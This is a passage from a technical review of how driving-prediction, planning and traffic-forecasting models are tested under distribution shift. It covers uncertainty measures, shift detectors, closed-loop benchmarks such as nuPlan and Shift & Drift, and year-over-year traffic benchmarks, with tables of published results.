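As in the accuracy tests, every network in the ensemble scores every proposed path, and the ensemble keeps the five paths with the highest average log-probabilities. If five networks propose ten paths each, they compute 250 scores per vehicle. RIP then averages the values of the five remaining paths and reverses the sign to get the uncertainty.

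In symbols, with $q_k$ for the probability according to network $k$,

$$U=-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ln q_k\big(y^{(d)}\mid x\big).$$

The uncertainty is high when the networks assign a low probability to even the best proposals. This can happen because several futures are possible, as when a car approaches a T-junction without indicating (data uncertainty), or because the training data contains too few similar situations (knowledge uncertainty). Only knowledge uncertainty is a sign of shift, and it is usually detected by measuring how much the networks' predictions differ.

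An average can hide that disagreement. Two networks' scores for a path average −20 if both give −20, or if one gives −10 and the other −30. Malinin and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which gives −20 in the first case and −30 in the second.

### Did the uncertainty still find the errors?

The next table gives the results for the ensemble of five behavioural-cloning networks, with weighted ADE as the error. Malinin and colleagues reported the areas, and the last column compares each one with the area expected from a random ranking.

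| Data | Weighted ADE | Retention area | Share of random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, Moscow | 1.028 m | 0.247 | 48% |
| Evaluation, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | 1.299 m | 0.305 | 47% |
| Development, Moscow | 1.012 m | 0.242 | 48% |
| Development, Skolkovo, Modiin and Innopolis | 1.133 m | 0.205 | 36% |

On the evaluation data, the area rose by 23% in the new cities and the error by 26%. The ranking by uncertainty therefore seems to have worked about as well in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Moscow, and larger errors explain the larger area.

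On the development data, the order is reversed. The error was 12% higher in the new places, but the area was 15% lower. The uncertainty values may have been better at ranking the forecasts by error there. Or a few vehicles may have accounted for most of the error, for example because more of the others were parked. Error concentrated in a few vehicles can be removed earlier than error spread over many, so the area would be smaller even if the ranking were no better.

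The reversal also depends on the measure. With cNLL, the retention area rose under both shifts, from 9.07 to 10.47 on the development data and from 9.20 to 16.85 on the evaluation data. So a smaller retention area in a new city is not evidence that the forecasts there are safer.

The same experiment shows the flaw in the F1 area. The behavioural-cloning ensemble's forecasts were worse in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor than in Moscow, yet its F1 area was slightly higher (65.6% against 65.0%). Both values are above the 61% that a forecaster with no unacceptable forecasts would get. F1 at 95% retention fell from 90.2% in Moscow to 87.5% in the other two cities, which fits the larger errors.

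The two network designs, behavioural cloning and the deep imitative model, differ more in uncertainty than in accuracy. On all the evaluation data together, the deep imitative model had the lower cNLL (56.73 against 65.20) but the larger retention area (15.16 against 10.57); lower is better for both. Malinin and colleagues conclude that behavioural cloning gives more informative uncertainty, since it had the smaller area despite being less accurate. Using five networks instead of one reduced behavioural cloning's area by 18% but its cNLL by only 4%, so the ensemble mainly improved how well forecasts were ranked by uncertainty. The larger ensemble slightly increased the deep imitative model's area.

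### Why the new cities were hard to recognise

Malinin and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty values could be used to distinguish shifted examples from in-distribution ones. They measured this by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen shifted example has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

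The behavioural-cloning ensemble scored 52.1% on the evaluation data and 49.2% on the development data. Subtracting the standard deviation did not help (51.4% on the evaluation data), and the best variant reached 54.5%. The uncertainty values could thus be used to find many of the bad forecasts, but they contained almost no information about which city a vehicle was in.

The team suggests that data uncertainty may be substantial in Moscow as well as in the new cities. A car at a familiar Moscow junction can have several likely futures, and so a higher uncertainty value than a parked car in Tel Aviv. This is plausible because it explains how the same values can rank errors well but detect the shift badly. The Tel Aviv scenes that resemble Moscow add to the difficulty, because no detector given only the scene could tell them apart from Moscow scenes.

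The weather results give some support to this explanation, because they compare measures of total uncertainty with measures of knowledge uncertainty alone. Within each task, every measure ranks the same forecasts, so differences in the F1 area come only from the ranking.

| Evaluation data | Uncertainty measure | F1-retention area | AUROC for detecting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Total: predicted variance | 52.4% | 66.0% |
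| Temperature | Knowledge: disagreement between models | 50.4% | 79.9% |
| Weather class | Total: low confidence | 58.2% | 66.2% |
| Weather class | Knowledge: disagreement between models | 56.9% | 83.7% |

Disagreement between the ten models was much better than total uncertainty for detecting the new climates and months, but slightly worse for finding the unacceptable forecasts. Measuring disagreement more directly might therefore help with vehicles too. However, the weather data have a more obvious shift than the vehicle data, in both climate and season, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

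### Detecting shift by forecasting the past

Later detectors use the predictor's internal representations instead of its output. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) fits a mixture of bell curves to the predictor's representations of familiar scenes to detect shift, and trains a separate network to estimate the size of the prediction error. Neither requires retraining the predictor. The detector's AUROC on Shifts is 56.8%.

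*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised this to 71.0%. The idea is that a network would need a larger correction to fit unfamiliar data. In training, the gradient gives the size of that correction. It measures how quickly the loss (the training error) changes as some quantity inside the network changes. But computing the gradient requires a known answer, and on the road the future path is not yet known.

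De Vita and colleagues get around this with the part of the path that the car has already observed. For Shifts, they split the 25 observed positions into the first 12 and the last 13 and stretch each part to 25 by interpolation. They freeze the predictor's encoder, the part that turns a scene into an internal description, and train a new decoder to forecast the second part from the first. When the car is driving, it can compare this forecast with what happened and calculate the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ straight away. The shift score is the length of the gradient with respect to $h_L$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer:

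$$S=\big\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\big\rVert_2.$$

To see how this differs from the loss, suppose the decoder predicts a position with a single bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by a distance $e$. The gradient with respect to the predicted position then has size $e/\sigma^2$. A 2-metre miss gives a gradient of 2 if $\sigma$ is 1 metre but only 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 2 metres. Misses that the decoder had treated as very unlikely count most. The actual score also depends on the weights of the last layer.

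The method needed both the gradient and the task of forecasting the past. The loss from forecasting the past had an AUROC of 51.0%, about the same as chance, and the last-layer gradient of an autoencoder, which only reconstructs the observed path, reached 50.6%. The choice of layer also mattered, since gradients taken at the encoder's output or over all parameters reached only about 60%. De Vita and colleagues report this comparison on Shifts itself. If they also used it to choose the layer, the 71% is somewhat optimistic.

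An AUROC of 71% is a clear improvement but still indicates weak detection of shifted scenes. If the scores for familiar and shifted scenes followed normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar scenes would flag only about 19% of shifted ones.

The team also tested the method on the first version of Argoverse. They removed one kind of movement from the training data at a time, trained the predictor HiVT on the rest, and used the removed movements as the shifted examples. The best of three standard detectors, which look for outliers in HiVT's internal representations, is shown for comparison.

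| Movement removed from training | AUROC, gradient score | AUROC, best standard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Top speed above the median | 79.2% | 70.8% |

These results are less solid than the ones on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues found that the removed movements often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method predicts, and that the results varied noticeably between runs. They blame unstable training caused by removing so much of the data. The reversed direction is a serious problem for a monitor, because a score that is mostly lower on shifted data has an AUROC below 50% unless someone reverses its sign. A car in an unfamiliar place has no labelled examples to show whether a high or a low score indicates shift.

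### Warning of a collision one second ahead

De Vita and colleagues then used the score to monitor a simulated driver. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning for three tasks in the Highway simulator and fitted the detector to 10,000 episodes without a collision. They tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collision episodes, they took the score one second before impact.

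| Task | AUROC, gradient score | AUROC, autoencoder | AUROC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Intersection | 96.1% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Roundabout | 95.8% | 85.1% | 91.1% |

The isolation forest is a standard method for finding outliers. Every detector did well on merging, so the intersection results are the strongest evidence for the gradient score. Calculating the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car that updates its plan ten times a second.

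This experiment is closer to what a safety monitor does, because the detector has to recognise an approaching failure instead of a new city. But half of the test episodes ended in a collision, whereas almost no drives on real roads do. If one second in 10,000 comes just before a collision, a detector that catches 90% of these seconds and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one. One second also leaves very little time to stop. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in a second, and it needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes hard at once.

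### Which signal a safety monitor needs

A shift detector estimates whether a scene resembles the training data, and an error predictor estimates how wrong the forecast will be. The two often differ. If a car trained in Moscow were driven in Tel Aviv, a perfect shift detector would trigger a request for help in every scene, even for parked cars, which are easy to forecast. The same detector would not trigger a request at a crowded Moscow junction, even if the forecast there was badly wrong. Malinin and colleagues make this point when they argue against scoring uncertainty estimates only by how well they separate shifted from unshifted data.

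A monitor that decides when to slow down or hand over control therefore needs a score that predicts forecast errors, and a retention curve tests this more directly than AUROC for detecting shift does. By this standard, the RIP ensemble is more useful than its AUROC of near 52% suggests. The gradient score has a better AUROC, but De Vita and colleagues published no retention curve for it on Shifts, so it is unclear whether it would identify bad forecasts better than the ensemble does. Retention curves can also be used with other datasets. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) uses them to test whether another driving predictor's knowledge uncertainty identifies its errors.

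Shift detection is still useful because an error predictor is also trained on the old conditions. If its training data included no snow, it may estimate a small error for a car that is about to slide. A shift score could then flag that low estimate as unreliable. Shift scores and statistical distances between whole datasets could also help a company decide where to record more data.

Even a good error estimate is not enough to decide what the car should do, because an error of 3 metres may be harmless if the other vehicle is driving away but dangerous if it is about to cross the car's path. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* does not specify how a planner should use its two scores. When planning the car's own path, *RuleFuser* (2024) gives more influence to a planner based on traffic rules in situations where the learned model is likely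 to do badly. The car can then keep driving without human intervention, but the rules also have to fit the unfamiliar situation.

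## Does accurate prediction under shift carry over to driving?

Nearly all the tests so far are open-loop. The forecaster receives a recorded scene, and the benchmark compares its prediction with what happened next. The prediction has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, a planner drives a simulated car, and its decisions determine where the car goes and therefore what input the planner receives next.

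### How small errors build up

Recordings of human driving mostly show cars in the middle of their lanes. If a planner trained on these recordings steers slightly wrong, the car moves to a position that is rare in the training data, where the planner's next decision is likely to be worse. The planner can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even on a familiar street.

A simplified calculation shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Suppose a planner has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each of $T$ steps. In an open-loop test, the car returns to the human driver's recorded path after every step, so the expected number of bad steps is $\varepsilon T$. In a closed-loop test, if the planner never recovers from its first mistake, every later step is bad too, and the expected number is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon=0.001$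 and 15 seconds of driving at ten steps per second, the expected number is 0.15 in the open-loop test and about 11 in the closed-loop test. Real planners often recover, but an open-loop test cannot measure how well.

### CARNOVEL's unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues introduced the RIP ensemble and CARNOVEL, an early closed-loop test of this kind. CARNOVEL uses CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns. The planners learned from an autopilot's drives in one town, then drove ten times on each of 27 routes with features that town lacked. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

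| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Learning by cheating, from camera images | 0% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by cheating, from the simulator's exact data | 3% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Deep imitative model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, average over networks | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, most pessimistic network | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

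Learning by cheating and the deep imitative model had previously scored almost 100% in a second CARLA town after training in the first. That town had familiar kinds of road, so the test did not show how badly they would do on roundabouts. Poor vision cannot be the only cause of these failures, since the planner that received exact data from the simulator completed no roundabout runs. RIP did better than the others except in the busy town, but it still failed on most roundabout runs.

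### nuPlan and its missing situations

CARLA's towns and traffic are artificial. The nuPlan simulator instead starts each scenario from a moment in a real recording, and a planner controls the car that made the recording. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive mode) or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance (reactive mode). Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100. Serious failures, such as a collision that is the planner's fault, reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of ratings for progress, comfort, speed and safety margins.

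A planner can score highly on nuPlan with little skill. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, point out that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 although it cannot change lanes. They looked for harder cases by examining the 51 test scenarios where it scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, such as a car starting off the road, and eight involved unrealistically dangerous behaviour by simulated vehicles. Another 13 were basic mistakes in ordinary driving. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, which the team also attributed largely to the simulator.

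Hallgarten and colleagues made the interPlan benchmark by altering nuPlan scenarios. It has ten scenarios of each of eight types: roadworks, an accident site, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane, and changing lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. No planner trained on the altered scenarios. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on nuPlan to 42 on interPlan, but was still the highest of the eight existing planners. The five learned planners scored between 50 and 75 on nuPlan and between 4 and 25 on interPlan.

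Those scores need careful interpretation. PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the correct lane, because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong one. Eighty scenarios are also too few to compare similar scores reliably, though *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has since used interPlan's tools to build another set of rare situations.

### New cities and noisy controls in Shift & Drift

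*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a much larger test, with 1,182 nuPlan scenarios converted from drone recordings in Sindelfingen (490), Stuttgart (206), Munich (205), Berlin (101) and San Francisco (180). The test is zero-shot, because the planners had trained only on nuPlan's recordings from the United States and Singapore. The new scenarios have many more pedestrians and cyclists, and include places such as car parks.

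A drone's fuller view matters more in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop one. When the recording was made from a car, a planner that leaves the recorded path may drive through space occupied by a road user missing from the recording. But a drone recording has no such car for the planner to replace, so the team picked a vehicle in each scenario. They discarded scenarios in which that vehicle's recorded path failed the simulator's checks.

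The "shift" part of the benchmark measures how planners cope with the new places. These are the results in non-reactive mode, where progress means distance along the route compared with the human driver's:

| Planner | Method | nuPlan score | Score in new places | Fall | Runs without an at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 48% | 89% | 50% |
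| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 60% | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 60% | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 58% | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 23% | 89% | 83% |
| Recorded human driver | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 6% | 100% | 99% |

Four of the planners score within about four points of each other on nuPlan, and you couldn't tell from those scores that CaRL would do so much better elsewhere. It leads mainly because it keeps moving. PDM-Closed and PLUTO avoided collisions about as often but covered half the human driver's distance or less. In reactive mode, CaRL again had the highest overall score (70.3, against 63.0 for PLUTO), but it caused collisions in 16% of runs, compared with 10% for PDM-Closed and 11% for PLUTO. Someone who cares mostly about collisions might prefer either of those two.

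The ranking of the other planners depends on how the cities are weighted. PLUTO scored 12 in Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenarios, and between 46 and 62 elsewhere. With all five cities weighted equally, PLUTO would average 47 and Diffusion Planner 33, but their published averages are almost the same. Diffusion Planner had the largest fall of any planner in Munich, from 89.9 to 21.5.

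Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed the scoring rules for the new places. For example, they halved the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5, and let a car stray 3 metres off the drivable area instead of 0.3. Under nuPlan's usual limits, the human drivers' score would have dropped from about 90 to 65, so some adjustment was reasonable. The falls in the table would have been at least as large under those limits, but part of any further fall would have come from rules that ordinary German driving breaks.

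Some of the drop in scores may come from the test scenarios being harder rather than unfamiliar, as with held-out cities in prediction benchmarks. Some of it also comes from the simulation. PLUTO's score on the same streets rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when other vehicles could react to it.

CaRL learned by trial and error in the simulator, so it had practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Its rewards were also close to nuPlan's scoring criteria, while the imitation planners had learned to copy human paths. Either difference could explain CaRL's lead, and the experiment does not separate them. CaRL was also the only planner in the test trained by reinforcement learning, so its lead is weak evidence about the method in general.

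The "drift" part adds noise to the planner's acceleration and steering commands, so that the car does not quite do what the planner intended. One kind of noise is independent at every step, like jitter. The other persists for a while, as a crosswind might:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon_k,\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $x_k$ is the error added to a command, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $\theta=2$ per second pulls it back towards zero, so an error fades over about half a second. At the highest noise level in non-reactive mode, the average scores over three runs were:

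| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | nuPlan, independent noise | nuPlan, persistent noise | New places, no noise | New places, persistent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

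With these settings, the persistent noise is only about half as large as the independent noise at any moment, yet it did more harm to every planner. This is what we would expect if errors build up, because independent errors partly cancel out while persistent ones keep pushing the car the same way. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and into oncoming traffic.

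Persistent noise lowered PDM-Closed's score by 22 points on nuPlan but by only 7 in the new places, and every other planner also lost less there, even as a percentage. These figures suggest that noise and new places do not compound each other, although Canevaro and colleagues describe them as doing so. Unsteady steering probably lowers the score less when the car is already stuck behind pedestrians.

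### Does a lower displacement error mean better driving?

Shift & Drift tests planners, but forecasts of other road users affect driving only through the planner that uses them. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this link directly. They trained predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts together, then measured their errors on nuPlan, which served as the shifted data. They then had two planners drive with the forecasts in 50 nuPlan scenes where the car had to interact with other road users. The single-path planner considers only the most likely path of each road user, while the contingency planner prepares for several and delays its choice between them. The "Mini" predictors have 50% to 86% fewer parameters.

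| Predictor | minFDE, familiar datasets | minFDE, nuPlan | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 1.23 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 m | 1.23 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 1.43 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 1.43 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.27 m | 1.46 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 3.20 m | 2.49 m | 0.580 | 0.805 |
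| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |

Calculated from these figures, the rank correlation between lower error on the familiar datasets and better driving is 0.20 with the contingency planner and 0.06 with the single-path planner. For error on nuPlan, it is 0.68 and 0.51. Accuracy on the shifted data therefore correlated more strongly with driving performance, which is some support for testing under shift. But with six predictors, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require about 0.89.

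The choice of planner mattered more than the choice among the learned predictors. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in 12% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2%. With the single-path planner, simple rules that extend each road user's present motion scored the same as MTR (0.697), even though their forecast errors on nuPlan were at least three times as large. However, these rules also led to the most collisions (18%).

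Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that forecasts also need to be stable over time. AutoBot's predicted paths changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's, which would force a planner that follows only one path to keep revising its plan. A standard prediction benchmark cannot detect this, because it uses only one forecast per scenario. The finding that small predictors work as well as large ones for driving is less certain. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one collision in 50 scenes and MTR had four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

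Displacement error seems to predict driving performance even less well when it is measured on a planner's own path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score in CARLA ($p=0.43$), but the seven pairs they list give −0.14. In a different simulator, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path than plans from completed runs (a median of 1.2 metres against 2.0).

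Open-loop scores can do better when they measure more than distance. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan for specific faults and combines the results:

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. The first two multiply everything else, so a smooth ride cannot make up for a crash. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. Collision avoidance alone had only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners scored above 98 out of 100 on it.

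The 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from planners that different teams trained and published, and newer planners may be better at everything. Both benchmarks also reward progress and penalise collisions. Wang and colleagues did not test planners in an unfamiliar city, so the result does not show that NAVSIM would rank them correctly there. They also cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among models of the same design, but not between designs.

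### What finished tracks leave out

Most prediction benchmarks, and nuPlan, supply finished tracks instead of the sensor data behind them. They can test how a forecaster handles changes in the way people drive in rain or darkness, but they largely hide how those conditions affect the cameras and lidar. An accurate forecaster cannot help if a car fails to detect a cyclist at night, but a benchmark may still supply the cyclist's complete track.

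The synthetic SHIFT dataset (2022), which is unrelated to Shifts, contains camera and lidar data rendered in the CARLA simulator under changing weather and light, sometimes with gradual changes within one drive. Researchers can use it to test how well a system detects and tracks road users as conditions worsen. Rendered rain may differ from real rain, though, and good detection is only one part of driving.

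Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses real camera images of rare events. End-to-end models plan the car's path directly from sensor data, so errors in perception, prediction and planning all affect the result. The researchers searched millions of miles of driving for events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic around roadworks, and kept 4,021 segments from situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Some cities appear only in the test set.

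For each event, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A plan gets the rating $r$ of a path if it stays close enough to it, and much less otherwise:

$$r\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, using whichever of the lengthwise and sideways ratios is larger. At 40 km/h or more, a plan may be up to 1.8 metres off sideways after five seconds. The benchmark takes the best result over the three paths, averages it over two moments (three and five seconds ahead), and raises anything below 4 to 4. A plan 40% beyond the limit of a path rated 10 therefore gets about the same score as one that turns the wrong way.

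The best model that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) raised this to 8.079 in May, and a smaller version scored 7.251 on a set of especially hard events. By October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) had reached 8.135, the highest published score, with a model trained on a different vehicle and camera layout. The model used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images and its own plans between the two setups.

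These scores measure how well models handle rare events, but not how much worse the models do there than in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark has no matching set of ordinary scenes. The training data also contain rare events of the same kinds. The benchmark includes sensor data, but it is still an open-loop test. It scores a plan for the next five seconds, and the car never has to continue from where that plan would have put it. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between displacement error and the raters' score. Nobody has yet published how well the raters' score predicts closed-loop driving.

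## How do traffic and city-data benchmarks test later years and new sensors?

Road authorities forecast traffic at fixed sensors, such as wire loops under the road that count passing cars. One model covers hundreds or thousands of sensors, and traffic at one can affect traffic at another. For example, a queue at one junction can reach the next sensor upstream a few minutes later. The usual task is to forecast the next 12 readings of every sensor from the last 12. If the sensors report every five minutes, the model forecasts the next hour from the last hour. Forecasting bike hires at docking stations or pedestrians at counting points takes the same form.

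### Where the links between sensors come from

Many models represent the sensors as a graph, in which a link between two sensors means that one helps to forecast the other. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *LargeST*, describe the common way to calculate the links from a map:

$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{if this is at least } r,\ \text{otherwise } 0.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the driving distance between sensors $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the distances. With the threshold $r=0.01$, two sensors a distance $\sigma$ apart have a link of strength 0.37, and sensors more than about $2.1\sigma$ apart have no link.

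Other models learn the links between sensors. They give each sensor a list of numbers, called a node embedding, and calculate the strength of each link from the two sensors' embeddings. Training adjusts the embeddings to reduce forecast error. A model can then link two distant roads that fill up together because commuters use both.

A new sensor has no embedding, so a model of this kind cannot forecast it without further training or some substitute. Old sensors can also cause trouble, through concept shift. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that closes in one district while a new one opens in another. Traffic that used to flow between the first district and its neighbour now goes elsewhere, but the model still links the two.

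### The same dates, one year later

Wang and colleagues built ST-OOD, a benchmark that trains each model on one year and tests it on the same dates in that year and the next, so both tests fall in the same season. For the hourly datasets, it uses January to 19 October of the first year for training and tuning, and 20 October to the end of December in both years for testing. The same-year test therefore covers weeks after the training period, as in an ordinary chronological split.

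The benchmark has six datasets: bike hires and taxi pickups in Chicago, requests to New York's 311 line for non-emergency services, pedestrians in Zurich, traffic speed in New York, and traffic flow in southern California. The number of places in each ranges from 71 city districts to 609 bike stations.

The team ran 13 models on each. The simplest is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that treats every place alike. STID adds a node embedding for each place to the same network. STGCN uses a graph, D²STGNN uses a graph that changes over time, and STAEformer is a transformer with node embeddings. The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in the training year and the following year. The last column shows the mean degradation across all 13 models.

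| Dataset | MLP | STID | D²STGNN | STAEformer | STGCN | Mean degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 requests | 3.29 → 4.51 | 3.15 → 4.45 | 3.17 → 4.51 | 3.18 → 4.51 | 3.21 → 4.45 | 40% |
| Bike hires | 2.73 → 3.53 | 2.42 → 3.39 | 2.37 → 4.14 | 2.64 → 4.48 | 2.52 → 4.15 | 54% |
| California flow | 26.3 → 27.8 | 23.2 → 54.4 | 23.8 → 58.8 | 23.6 → 47.5 | 24.9 → 100.5 | 116% |
| Zurich pedestrians | 60.4 → 63.1 | 51.2 → 61.0 | 52.6 → 76.0 | 52.6 → 65.8 | 58.3 → 85.8 | 30% |
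| New York speed | 8.28 → 7.66 | 7.58 → 9.43 | 7.54 → 9.89 | 7.68 → 9.46 | 7.63 → 10.66 | 21% |
| Taxi pickups | 52.3 → 77.5 | 45.2 → 71.8 | 45.0 → 74.1 | 46.6 → 80.8 | 48.6 → 83.2 | 67% |

The MLP was close to the worst of the 13 models in the training year, but a year later it ranked second on average, behind STID. It was still one of the three worst models on 311 requests, and D²STGNN still had a lower error on taxi pickups.

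Wang and colleagues write that every model got worse, but on the New York speed data the MLP and two other models improved. The result also depends on the error measure, since on 311 requests RMSE rose by 40% while the mean percentage error fell by 4%. This can happen when the counts are larger, so the higher RMSE may partly reflect busier weeks rather than poorer forecasts.

### Too complex, or too attached to each place?

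The team attributes the losses mainly to overfitting by complex models. Comparing STID with the MLP suggests a narrower cause, the node embeddings, because the two models differ only in those. On the California flow data, the MLP's mean absolute error (MAE) rose from 16.07 to 16.23 vehicles, while STID's rose from 14.27 to 36.76. STID is one of the smallest models in the test, so its size can't explain the larger increase.

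All 13 models fit this pattern. The MLP and two networks that forecast each sensor from its own past, LSTM and WaveNet, had 1% to 2% more error on California traffic flow a year later. The other ten use sensor embeddings, links between sensors, or both, and their errors rose by 73% to 339%. The information these ten had stored about particular sensors and how they relate no longer held in the later year, which was evidently not much harder to forecast in itself.

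Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, which sets a random share of the embedding's numbers to zero during training so that the model relies on them less. On California flow, a moderate rate reduced STID's RMSE in the later year from 54 to 24 but raised it by about 3 in the training year. They tried rates from 0 to 0.5, but a developer would have to choose a rate before the later year's data exist.

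### Four road networks and three later years

The same team looked more closely at roads in a second study. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, took four standard datasets of California traffic flow and collected the same dates from one year later. These are some of the MAEs:

| Dataset | LSTM | Graph WaveNet | AGCRN |
|---|---|---|---|
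| PEMS03, 2018 → 2019 | 16.2 → 16.5 | 14.4 → 16.1 | 15.4 → 18.9 |
| PEMS04, 2018 → 2019 | 23.4 → 24.3 | 18.5 → 33.2 | 19.2 → 45.6 |
| PEMS08, 2016 → 2017 | 16.5 → 16.8 | 14.6 → 34.9 | 14.9 → 48.6 |

The LSTM figures for PEMS08 come from ST-OOD, which uses the same 170 sensors. Graph WaveNet combines a map-based graph with a learned one, while AGCRN uses only a learned graph. Both had lower error than the LSTM on every dataset in the training year, but a year later they no longer did on PEMS04 and PEMS08. On PEMS07, AGCRN's error rose from 21.7 to 56.2.

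Wang and colleagues compare each sensor's relation to its neighbours in the two years using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. They conclude that the relations between sensors had changed, but only a little in PEMS03.

The data do not rule out a less interesting explanation, that the later year's sensors were in a different order or included some wrong ones. Either error could make models that store information about each sensor fail badly while barely affecting the LSTM, and Kendall's τ would also show a change. The team states that the sensors are identical, but the standard releases contain little information for matching them. According to Liu and colleagues, PEMS03 comes with one item of information per sensor and the other three datasets with none, and PEMS03 is the one where the graph models held up. This evidence is circumstantial, and traffic may really have changed. The New York speed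 data and Zurich pedestrian data come from other sources and show a milder version of the same pattern, so some of the effect is probably real. Its size in California is doubtful until someone checks the sensors' identities.

The results also vary between the two studies. Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS08 was almost the same in both for the training year (14.7 and 14.6), but a year later it was 25.4 in ST-OOD and 34.9 in the second study.

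### What the pandemic years add and confuse

The second study trained models on New York traffic speeds from March to May 2019 and tested them on the following three years. The table gives the MAE.

| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.19 | 4.50 | 6.07 | 5.54 |
| Graph WaveNet | 4.77 | 6.79 | 7.41 | 5.99 |
| STAEformer | 4.70 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 6.02 |
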